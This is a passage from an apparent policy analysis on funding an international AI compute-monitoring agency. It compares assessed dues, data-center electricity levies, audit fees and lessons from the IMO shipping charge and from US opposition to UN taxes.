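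The fund had no protection from changes in the price of carbon credits. If a project earned 1 million credits, the fund got 20,000. These were worth €400,000 at €20 each, roughly the price in 2008, but only €10,000 at 50 cents, about the price in early 2013. Credit sales raised roughly $200 million in total. After the market collapsed, the fund turned to voluntary contributions from governments, according to UNU-CPR's *Workshop on Innovative Resource Mobilization Strategies for International Organizations* (2025). The fund is due to receive a larger share of proceeds, 5 percent, in the new carbon market under the Paris Agreement.

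One advantage of the mechanism was that the share went to the fund under the market's rules, so no treasury had to collect the money and pass it on. Governments that auctioned compute permits could likewise give an agency a percentage of every sale. However, the auctions would have to raise $11 billion a year to pay for the medium agency at 2 percent, or $4.4 billion at 5 percent. Christoph's permit system, as worked through in the section on tax bases, would raise only $100 million, which would not pay for the agency even if it received all the proceeds.

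A monitoring agency would also depend on how members run the permit market. A government that issued too many permits to please its AI companies would weaken the limits and cut the agency's income. A minimum permit price would help, provided that members could not change it on their own.

### Dues based on a formula

Governments could avoid a new tax by paying assessed contributions. They would need to agree on the agency's budget and a formula for splitting the cost among themselves. The agency would then collect money from a few dozen governments instead of thousands of taxpayers.

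Curl wants the formula to reflect what members gain from the organization, as the formulas based on shipping tonnage and trade shares do. For a joint research body, Curl suggests counting researchers or their papers. If CERN charged this way, Italy would pay more than Germany despite its smaller economy, because Italians make up 16.1 percent of CERN's personnel and Germans 9.3 percent. Curl would cap each member's dues and could separate them from voting rights, as CERN does by giving each member one vote.

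AI compute is the obvious counterpart of tonnage, because a country with more AI chips gives inspectors more to check. But the shipping formula can produce odd results. Panama and Liberia are among the largest contributors to the International Maritime Organization because foreign owners register so many ships there. A compute formula would need a rule for data centers that American companies own in other countries. If they counted toward the host country's share, each country's payment would reflect how much inspectors have to check there. Assigning them to the owner's country would put the cost closer to those who profit, but it would raise America's already large share.

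*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the closest thing to an official text for an AI monitoring body, uses neither method. The draft is on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and comes from people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Its limits on training are similar to those in the institute's other draft. It would create an International Superintelligence Agency and fund its regular budget through compulsory contributions. Members would divide the budget by a scale derived from the UN's, with a minimum and maximum set by the agency's 15-member Executive Council.

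Members could also make voluntary contributions, but the draft directs these to research on AI safety and to helping countries use safe AI. Inspections would rely on the regular budget, which fits Curl's advice to protect core work from donors. But the funding article gives no percentages and sets no penalty for late payment.

### Splitting a $500 million budget (original calculations)

The UN scale mostly reflects national income, with discounts for poor and indebted countries. For 2025 to 2027, the United States pays 22 percent, the maximum, and China pays about 20 percent. The minimum is 0.001 percent.

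For compute, the comparison below uses Phillips-Robins and colleagues' estimate that the United States hosted around 75 percent of the world's high-performance AI compute in 2025. Epoch AI put China's share that year at about 15 percent, using a dataset that covers only part of the world's large clusters. A budget of $500 million would pay for an agency between the medium and large ones.

| Member | By the UN scale | By share of AI compute |
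|---|---:|---:|
| United States | $110 million | $375 million |
| China | $100 million | $75 million |
| Small state with no AI data centers | $5,000 | $0 |
| Small state with one 100-megawatt AI data center | $5,000 | $2.9 million |

The last row assumes that the site runs constantly and that electricity is a fair measure of compute. One data center would then increase the small state's dues almost 600-fold. A levy on the site would easily cover the increase, but the government would have to adopt the levy before hosting the data center. Otherwise, its other taxpayers would pay.

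Basing contributions on compute instead of the UN scale would more than triple what the United States pays. American governments have fought to lower their share before, and in 2000 the UN General Assembly cut the maximum from 25 percent to 22 under American pressure. Applying that maximum to a compute formula would defeat the formula's purpose, because the United States would pay $110 million and the other members would pay $390 million, although they host only a quarter of the compute.

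If only the United States and China joined, they would split the whole budget. The United States would pay about $262 million and China $238 million under the UN scale, or $417 million and $83 million under the compute formula. The two governments would therefore have to bargain over which formula to use, and either could refuse to join.

A compromise would be to use each method for half the budget. If all countries took part, the United States would pay $242.5 million and China $87.5 million. The small state with no data centers would owe $2,500, which even a poor state could afford.

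The compute formula has an advantage that these totals hide. If members measure compute by the electricity that AI-focused data centers use, it works out the same as a uniform levy:

$500 million ÷ 150 million megawatt-hours = $3.33 per megawatt-hour

A country with 1 percent of the electricity use would owe $5 million, which is what it would collect by charging its own sites $3.33. Every member could pay its dues from the same tax at the same rate, so companies would have no tax reason to prefer one member over another.

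Under the UN scale, the United States would have to charge its AI-focused data centers about $0.98 per megawatt-hour to raise $110 million. China would have to charge $4.44 to raise $100 million, if its share of AI electricity is also 15 percent. Chinese chips may need more power for the same work, in which case China's rate would be lower. Even $4.44 is too little to make many data centers relocate, but China could fairly complain that its companies paid over four times as much per megawatt-hour for the same inspections. It could avoid this by paying part of its dues from other revenue.

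A compute formula also gives governments a reason to declare too few chips, whereas the UN scale is based on national income, which doesn't depend on what inspectors find. If the United States hid a tenth of its compute, its share under the formula would fall from 75 percent to about 73 percent, saving it around $10 million a year. The saving is trivial for a country willing to break a treaty, but it might tempt a finance ministry to be careless about declaring borderline sites.

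### Charging for audits

Some international bodies support themselves largely by selling services. The World Intellectual Property Organization gets roughly 95 percent of its revenue from fees, mostly from a system that lets inventors file one international patent application instead of a separate one in each country. Franczak and Abrar put the organization's fee income at more than $500 million a year. The ITU had handled satellite filings for free since 1963, but it introduced fees after a 1998 conference because demand had grown and filings were backlogged. It now gets about a fifth of its revenue from filing fees, publications and data services.

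Curl's proposed audits would bring in roughly $10 million a year from about 45 companies, each paying around $200,000. Curl thinks the companies could afford it because public companies in the United States spend an average of $2.2 million complying with the financial reporting rules of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

The $10 million would cover only a quarter of the small agency's cost. The same 45 companies would have to pay $4.9 million each to fund the medium agency, or $11 million each for a $500 million budget. Even $11 million is less than 1 percent of the cost of the 10^27 FLOP training run priced earlier. The largest developers could pay that, but many of the 45 don't train models near that scale. A charge that rises with the size of a company's training would be fairer, though it would be more like a tax.

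Unlike a tax, a fee normally has to bear some relation to the service the payer receives. A developer benefits from an audit that lets it sell its models in every member country. It benefits much less from inspections of a rival's data center or a chip factory, so courts might treat a fee that covers those inspections as a tax, which only the legislature can impose. Audit fees are therefore better suited to paying for audits than to supporting a whole inspectorate.

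One practical advantage is that governments could adopt them without a treaty on taxation, by passing national laws that require an audit and accept the agency's certificate. Like the patent system, this would save companies from repeating the same work in several countries.

### The Global Fund for AI

The UN's plan for a Global Fund for AI relies on donations, and its slow progress is a warning about that approach. The initial $1 billion to $3 billion would spend two to four years helping the least prepared countries build AI capacity, and none of it would pay for monitoring.

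One of its funding ideas is nevertheless close to a levy. A consortium of technology platforms would donate 0.01 to 0.05 percent of the value of certain transactions, which would raise $100 million to $500 million on $1 trillion of transactions. The United Nations compares the idea with the airline ticket levy but describes it as "donation-based rather than taxation-based." An agency could not hire career inspectors on that basis, because companies could leave the consortium whenever they wanted and members would have slightly higher costs than companies that never joined.

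The fund has made little visible progress since the report came out in July 2025. In a speech soon afterward, published by the United Nations, Guterres promised to start consulting governments and potential funders. UN News' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund* (2026) reports that he called for $3 billion at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Five months later in Shanghai, he said he would soon present recommendations for the fund, according to Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026). The fund was still a proposal at the Bridgetown summit on November 23, and Guterres leaves office at the end of December.

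The summit also kept money for AI separate from oversight of AI. Guterres asked governments to develop a framework for managing AI's risks within a year, including independent oversight of advanced models. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that the summit's call for more investment concerned AI capacity in the Global South. Participants proposed that governments, businesses and philanthropies share regional pools of chips. Like the fund, an agreement on oversight could easily win broad support in principle without obliging anyone to pay.

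### Keeping treasuries from diverting the money

A government that collects a levy to pay for inspectors may spend some of it on other things. Only 57 percent of the French ticket tax reached Unitaid in 2023. French law sends the tax to a solidarity fund with wider purposes, so the rest wasn't necessarily diverted or wasted. But an agency that expected the whole amount would have been €160 million short.

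The UN has had a similar problem with a levy it charges donors. Under a 2018 reform, donors are supposed to add 1 percent to tightly earmarked gifts for development work, to pay for coordination among UN agencies. Donors apply the charge inconsistently, and it raised about $60 million in 2023, less than the UN had projected. Having several agencies collect it also added administrative costs.

A treaty can limit diversion by making governments owe a fixed sum instead of a share of their tax revenue. Suppose a country owes $5 million and raises $5 million from its data centers. If its treasury spends $2 million of that on hospitals, it still owes the agency $5 million and has to find the missing $2 million elsewhere. If the treaty required it to pass on only what was left of the levy after national deductions, the agency would lose that $2 million.

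Fixed dues and a domestic levy work better together than either does alone. The dues give the agency a predictable income, and the levy lets each government pay them without drawing directly on money for schools or hospitals. France's separate solidarity fund is a reasonable model for holding the money, as long as national law names the agency as the recipient.

### Large payers and their influence

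The country that pays the most can threaten to stop paying. This risk is greatest under the compute formula. That formula charges countries fairly for inspections, but the United States, which would be inspected most, would supply three-quarters of the budget. Suppose the agency has $500 million in reserve, a full year's spending. If the United States stopped paying its $375 million a year, the reserve would cover the gap for 16 months. Under the UN scale, the gap would be $110 million a year, and the reserve would last about four and a half years.

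The MIRI draft would give large payers little formal power. Each member would have one vote in the conference that adopts the budget. The Executive Council, which recommends the budget, would include the five permanent members of the UN Security Council but give none of them a veto. Recalling the agency's director would require a two-thirds majority of the Council, so the United States could not do it alone.

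The United States seems unlikely to pay $375 million a year on those terms. At a Security Council meeting on AI in September 2026, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance," according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). American negotiators would probably ask for a lower share, a larger say over the budget, or both. A lower share would be safer for the agency. Charging the United States $242.5 million under the mixed formula would also leave a smaller annual gap if the country stopped paying, so a full reserve would last more than two years.

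Companies could gain influence too. Amazon accounts for about 30 percent of capital spending by the four large technology companies in the revenue estimates. If it paid a similar share of a voluntary charge, it could threaten to withdraw unless inspections were gentler. With a compulsory tax, its best option is to lobby its government, which is slower and more visible. Audit fees create a subtler problem, because an inspector who depends on a client's payments may hesitate to fail it. The agency could reduce this risk by charging the same fee whatever the result and not letting companies choose a different auditor.

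### An agency that needs AI to grow

An agency funded by a tax on each megawatt-hour used for AI would have a serious conflict of interest if it had to recommend a halt to AI development, because stopping half of the taxed activity would cut its income by half.

The conflict would be worse if the agency could also decide what counts as taxable. Under the MIRI draft, the director can lower the size threshold for monitoring a cluster of chips, and the change takes effect immediately for 30 days if waiting would be a security risk. If a levy applied to every monitored cluster, lowering the threshold would also give the agency more money. Companies would then have good reason to suspect its motives, even when the risk was real. The treaty should therefore define the taxed sites separately from the monitored ones, and only the members should be able to change that definition.

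Setting the budget first and then dividing it among countries according to their AI computing removes most of the conflict. If every country halved its AI computing, their shares would stay the same and the agency would still receive $500 million. If only the United States halved its use, its share would fall from 75 percent to 60, or $300 million. China's share would rise from 15 percent to 24, and its dues from $75 million to $120 million. A country that restrained AI development while others didn't would therefore pay less, and the others would make up the difference.

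Companies that pay the agency directly could have a minimum charge. Faivre and Cen describe an electricity tariff in Ohio that makes large data centers pay for at least 85 percent of the capacity they have reserved, for up to 12 years, even if they use less. The tariff is meant to keep households from paying for unused power lines. An AI treaty could require companies to pay most of their expected charge for a few years after a halt to training, when inspectors would still have to check that the chips stayed idle.

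Members would still control the agency's budget, and they might cut it if they lost interest or disliked its findings. Fixing the budget for several years at a time would make that harder. So would a rule that keeps the previous budget in force, adjusted for inflation, until members agree on a new one.

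## Getting governments to agree and keep paying

Inspectors can't reach most of the world's AI chips unless the United States and China let them in. The estimates used to divide the agency's budget put about 75 percent of high-performance AI compute in the United States, about 15 percent in China, and roughly 10 percent in all other countries combined.

A few other governments matter because of what their companies make. Taiwan produces most advanced chips, the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest circuits, and Japan and South Korea supply other equipment and memory. Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* notes that many steps in this supply chain have only one to three companies. By contrast, 6 to 59 manufacturers make each of the dual-use goods that nuclear exporters have agreed to control. The chipmaking countries could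 therefore deny chips to a government that refuses inspections.

Taiwan's membership would be awkward because it doesn't belong to the UN and China claims it as Chinese territory. The World Trade Organization avoided this problem by admitting Taiwan as a separate customs territory. An AI agreement could use similar wording if China accepted it.

### Why a country might stay out

A country outside the agreement would still benefit from inspections elsewhere, and it could attract data centers by leaving them untaxed. If every country takes part, a tax of $3.33 per megawatt-hour on AI-focused data centers would cover a $500 million budget. If countries with a fifth of the electricity use stay out, the rate for the others rises to $4.17. A 500-megawatt data center would then save about $18 million a year by operating in an untaxed country.

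That is little for a site that earns almost $1 billion a month. Escaping the rest of the agreement could be worth much more. If members banned large training runs, a developer might pay a lot for a place to run one, and the host could charge a higher electricity tax than the members do. The reward for staying out therefore depends more on the treaty's strictness than on the levy's rate.

Belfield proposes access to chips as the reward for joining. An International AI Agency would certify each country's rules for advanced AI. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without certification could not import the most advanced chips. The exporters would start by registering every chip under a unique number, then track each chip's owners and carry out random audits. Security features built into the chips would come later.

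Members could add payment to the conditions for certification. A 500-megawatt site with 250,000 chips would owe $14.6 million a year at $3.33 per megawatt-hour. If the operator replaced a quarter of its chips each year, at the H100's price of $31,000 each, it would spend $1.9 billion a year on new chips. A government that cared about its AI industry would have a strong reason to pay its dues rather than lose access to those chips.

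The threat is much weaker against the two countries whose consent matters most. China can use Huawei's chips instead, though they are less efficient and Huawei makes far fewer of them. The United States designs most of the leading chips and already decides who may buy them. The penalty also works slowly, because a country that loses its certification can keep using the chips it has. Belfield acknowledges that such institutions may take decades to build, and that the case for them would be much weaker if developers no longer needed so much computing power.

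### The proposed charge on shipping

The closest recent test of an international levy is the Net-Zero Framework, the International Maritime Organization's (IMO) proposed charge on ships' greenhouse gas emissions. According to the IMO (2025), it would cover ships of more than 5,000 gross tons, which produce 85 percent of international shipping's carbon dioxide. Each ship would have to cut its emissions per unit of energy by increasing amounts over time. Ships that missed the target could buy credits from cleaner ships or pay into an international fund, which would reward clean ships and help poorer countries.

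According to *Nations agree carbon-pricing system to steer shipping towards net-zero* (Gabbatiss, 2025), a ship in 2028 would owe $380 per ton for emissions above an easier target, a 4 percent cut, and $100 per ton for emissions between that target and a harder one, a 17 percent cut. A ship that burned 25,000 tons of ordinary fuel oil a year would emit about 93,000 tons of greenhouse gases. It would pay $380 per ton on 4 percent of them and $100 per ton on the next 13 percent, or $2.6 million in total. Researchers at University College London expected the charge to raise $11 billion to $12 billion a year at first, about 50 times the cost of the medium agency.

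The IMO didn't need a new treaty for this, because it could amend an existing one on pollution from ships. According to the IMO, an amendment needs the support of two-thirds of the treaty's members that vote yes or no. Members then have at least ten months to object. The amendment takes effect six months later for every member that hasn't objected, unless a third of members, or members with half the world's shipping tonnage, object. Governments that want an AI levy have no such treaty to amend.

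In April 2025, the IMO's environment committee approved the plan by 63 votes to 16. More than 60 countries had wanted a simpler levy on every ton of emissions, but supporters gave that up to seek a compromise. Saudi Arabia, which opposed the plan, had called the vote. The United States had already walked out of the talks. Gabbatiss wrote at the time that its absence did not obviously disrupt the talks, since it isn't among the biggest players in international shipping.

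The United States then campaigned against adoption. In August 2025, four cabinet secretaries called the plan a global carbon tax on Americans "levied by an unaccountable UN organization" and warned other members that the United States would "not hesitate to retaliate" (Rubio, Lutnick and colleagues, *Joint Statement on Protecting American Consumers and Shipping Industries*, 2025). The threats eventually included sanctions and visa restrictions, according to ABC News' *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions* (2026).

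When the committee met in October 2025 to adopt the plan, it voted to adjourn for a year instead. *Discussions on adoption of Net-Zero Framework adjourned to 2026* (2025) reports that Saudi Arabia proposed the delay and that it passed 57 to 49. Postponing required only a simple majority, but adoption would have needed 71 of the same 106 votes. Some of the 57 may have supported the plan and wanted more time, but the plan would have needed at least 22 of their votes to pass.

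The two sides described the next meeting, in spring 2026, differently. IMO's *Marine Environment Protection Committee “back on track” towards consensus* (2026) reports that nearly 100 delegations spoke and that the committee set up a working group to resolve their concerns. In a State Department statement, *U.S. Coalition Fractures Support For The IMO Global Carbon Tax*, Pigott (2026) boasted of having forced the organization to negotiate on alternatives without the charge. Both accounts may be accurate, because the committee also invited members to propose changes to the text it had approved.

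By late November the working group still had no agreed text. Several delegations were arguing that the pollution treaty doesn't allow compulsory contributions, according to Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026). The committee met from November 30 to December 4 and again did not vote on adoption, agreeing only on the outline of a new text. *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (Gao, 2026) reports that the next talks, in April 2027, will deal with this text instead of the 2025 plan. Under the outline, the rules would take effect in 2029 and ships would have to comply from January 2030.

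Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) reports that the compromise would start with one target instead of two, at a level that members still have to negotiate. Shipowners could also invest in clean shipping projects instead of paying into the fund, and might earn a return. If a similar concession let AI companies satisfy the levy by spending the money on their own safety projects, the monitoring agency would get nothing and could not operate.

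Most countries still supported the core of the plan, including the fund, according to World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026). But the IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, thought that forcing a decision could make the rules harder to implement and verify later. An AI agency would face the same risk, because its inspectors would need cooperation from the governments that lost the vote.

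Some of the opposition was particular to shipping. Oil producers would lose sales if ships changed fuels, and the sums were far larger than an AI agency needs. But the United States could help stall this charge even though it is a modest shipping power. Its opposition would be much harder to overcome in AI, where it hosts most of the computing. Countries can also enforce a shipping charge by inspecting any ship that enters their ports, whatever its flag, but they have no equivalent access to data centers in other countries.

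### American resistance to international taxes

American politicians have objected to international taxes for decades. The Congressional Research Service's *Global Taxation and the United Nations* (2002) begins its history in 1996, when Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali suggested taxing things such as currency trades and international travel to support the UN. He saw it as an advantage that the UN would no longer be "under the daily financial will of the Member States." Opponents saw that independence as a step toward world government. Supporters of an independent agency to monitor AI want it to have the same financial independence.

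Congress responded by barring voluntary American contributions to the UN if it taxed any US citizen or company. The president had to certify 15 days before each payment that the UN was not trying to do so. In 1999, Congress also allowed the US to pay its overdue dues only if the UN neither imposed nor promoted such a tax.

That same year, a report for the UN Development Programme suggested a "bit tax" on data sent over the internet, to pay for internet access in poor countries. A person who sent 100 long emails a day would have owed 1 cent. The idea drew criticism despite the low rate, and a 2001 law stopped the UN from using American money for any activity related to taxing the internet. The U.S. Code (2009) still listed that law. The same rate of one cent per megabyte would now add about $30 to an hour of high-quality video.

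The shipping dispute has led to new bills in the U.S. Congress. The Senate's *UNtaxed Act*, which Mike Lee of Utah introduced in November 2025, would bar the UN and its affiliated bodies from charging Americans any tax or fee without a Senate-approved treaty. A House bill would go further and end all American funding for any UN agency that tried to tax Americans, according to its supporter August Pfluger in Fox News' *Trump cracks jokes to the United Nations during general assembly*.

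These measures are a strong reason for Congress to collect an American levy and pay dues from it. A tax that Congress adopts is not a UN tax, even if some of the revenue goes abroad. Direct payments from companies to the agency would be riskier, and Lee's bill would also apply to audit fees if the agency were affiliated with the UN. The IMO denies that its shipping charge is a carbon tax, partly on the grounds that the money would go to an international fund instead of national treasuries. That argument is unlikely to reassure American critics, who object to sending the money to an international fund.

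National taxes can also provoke US retaliation if they fall mainly on American companies. France began taxing the revenue of large digital companies in 2019, and the United States threatened tariffs on French goods. Canada abandoned its digital services tax in June 2025, the day before the first payments were due, after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. A levy on AI services sold to local customers would probably draw the same reaction. An electricity levy is easier to defend because it applies to every large data center in the country, whoever owns it.

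The UN is also negotiating a framework convention on international tax cooperation and a separate protocol on taxing services that companies sell across borders. The United States left those talks in February 2025, and the other countries are supposed to finish in 2027. The convention could help governments agree on who may tax AI services, but it would coordinate national taxes and would not by itself send money to a monitoring agency.

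### Government positions in late 2026

Trump also plans to tax data centers, but his aim is to keep them in the United States. On November 20, he promised a "tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centers abroad (Stan, 2026, *Trump says he will tax US companies that build data centres abroad*). He gave no rate, had not yet told administration officials, and mentioned only one example, a company that wants to build in Finland.

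Such a tax might discourage companies from moving to countries that refuse to join a monitoring agreement, but as described it would also penalize building in countries that join. If it worked, the United States would owe a larger share of a compute-based budget. With 85 percent of the world's AI compute instead of 75 percent, it would owe $425 million of a $500 million budget instead of $375 million.

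Trump also said that he and President Xi Jinping had agreed to work on "joint guard rails" for AI, again without details. In its account of their November meeting in Shenzhen, China said that AI should always remain under human control. In September, the United States had announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for discussing incidents, according to Axios. These are useful steps toward an agreement, but the announced terms include neither inspections nor a way to pay for them.

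Britain's proposal comes closer to monitoring. On November 30, Prime Minister Andy Burnham's office announced that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. Independent checks need money, but funding is not among the announced topics. Britain could add funding without proposing an international tax by asking members to agree on a budget and a formula for dues.

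### Rival claims on the revenue

Every government that taxes AI will hear from people who want the money spent at home. Warren and Casar would use it for social programs and jobs, and Virginia has used its electricity tax for health care. Climate campaigners also have a claim to the money. The task force that Tubiana co-leads urged countries at November's climate summit to explore levies on polluting sectors, according to MarineLink's *IMO Talks End Without Decision on Shipping Carbon Price* (2026). The summit ended without an agreement.

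People who live near data centers can bargain with the companies directly. Trump has encouraged them to do so and described one place, which he didn't name, where each resident receives $10,000. Paying 10,000 people that much would cost a developer $100 million, or almost seven years of the monitoring levy on a 500-megawatt site. AI companies can probably afford both payments, but residents can block a building permit, while foreign inspectors can't vote and have few allies among legislators.

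Supporters of monitoring might do better to ask for a small part of a popular domestic tax than to compete with it. Salinas's electricity tax would give five federal funds about $352 million each. If half of the agency's dues followed the UN scale and half followed compute, the United States would owe about $107 million for the medium agency. Paying that from the tax would leave $331 million for each fund. The large agency would be much harder to fund this way, because the United States would owe $970 million and each fund would get only $158 million.

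A small share is also easy to cut when budgets are tight, so the tax law would need to require payment of the dues before any money goes to the domestic funds. Supporters of the domestic programs would probably resist this, but because the dues would take only 6 percent of the revenue, they might accept it in return for the inspectors' supporters voting for the tax.

### Whether money is the main obstacle

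Curl argues that politics is probably a larger barrier than funding to an agency that enforces AI standards. A country that worries about AI's strategic importance has little reason to defer to such an agency if it and a few allies can write standards and export controls themselves. The few countries that control the chip supply chain have even less reason to share that control. Curl also warns against assuming that more money would make an organization succeed, because the main obstacle may be fear of leaked secrets.

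The cost estimates support this argument. Countries other than the United States and China account for about 30 percent of data centers' electricity use, or roughly 146 terawatt-hours in 2025. They could pay for the medium agency with a levy of $1.51 per megawatt-hour on all their data centers. But they host only a tenth of high-performance AI compute, so their inspectors could visit few of the important sites, and more money would not get them into those in the United States or China.

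An agency needs secure funding once it exists, even though funding alone can't create one. Curl makes this point too, arguing that an agency that depends on donations can't risk upsetting its donors. Secure funding can also stop governments from quietly weakening the agency.

Members of the nuclear test ban organization have kept paying for remote monitoring through a political deadlock that began in the 1990s, but the organization still can't carry out on-site inspections because its treaty is not in force. An AI agency in the same position could maintain a chip register and publish assessments, but it could not enter a data center without permission.

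Curl's argument is therefore stronger for the period before an agreement, and supporters should avoid a funding plan that makes agreement harder. In the shipping talks, the compulsory charge became one of the main things governments fought over. Negotiators could avoid such a fight in an AI treaty by requiring governments only to pay dues and letting each one decide whether to raise the money by taxing data centers.

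### Starting with a few countries or with a treaty

A few willing countries could begin with the small agency, much as France's airline ticket levy began. If governments other than the United States and China shared its $40 million cost, they would need to collect only about 27 cents per megawatt-hour from their data centers. The early members would have time to test tax returns, build a reserve and show that companies don't leave. If Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea were among them, they could also register new chips at the factory, including those bound for American data centers. The United States might see that as interference with its companies and press its allies to stop.

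A small group might also stay small, as happened with the ticket levy. Its companies would then pay for monitoring that benefits everyone, while the most powerful developers remained outside the group.

Starting with a treaty would give inspectors legal access and bind every member to pay. It would also take longer, and the shipping talks show that seeking consensus can weaken a plan most countries already support. An AI treaty could avoid some of this by letting countries join without unanimous agreement on the text, but it would still achieve little without the United States and China.

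Governments could combine the approaches by adopting tax laws that take effect only when enough others have done the same. Each country could then act early without putting its own companies at a disadvantage. If the threshold is 80 percent of the world's AI compute, the United States has to join, but the levy could begin without China if nearly everyone else took part. Above 85 percent, both have to join. A high threshold would reassure companies that their main rivals will pay too, but it would also let either the United States or China block the levy.

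For that reason, the threshold should apply only to the full levy for inspections. Until it is reached, the early members could pay for the small agency from their ordinary budgets. They could also use the agency's register to check whether the countries with the tax had reached the threshold.
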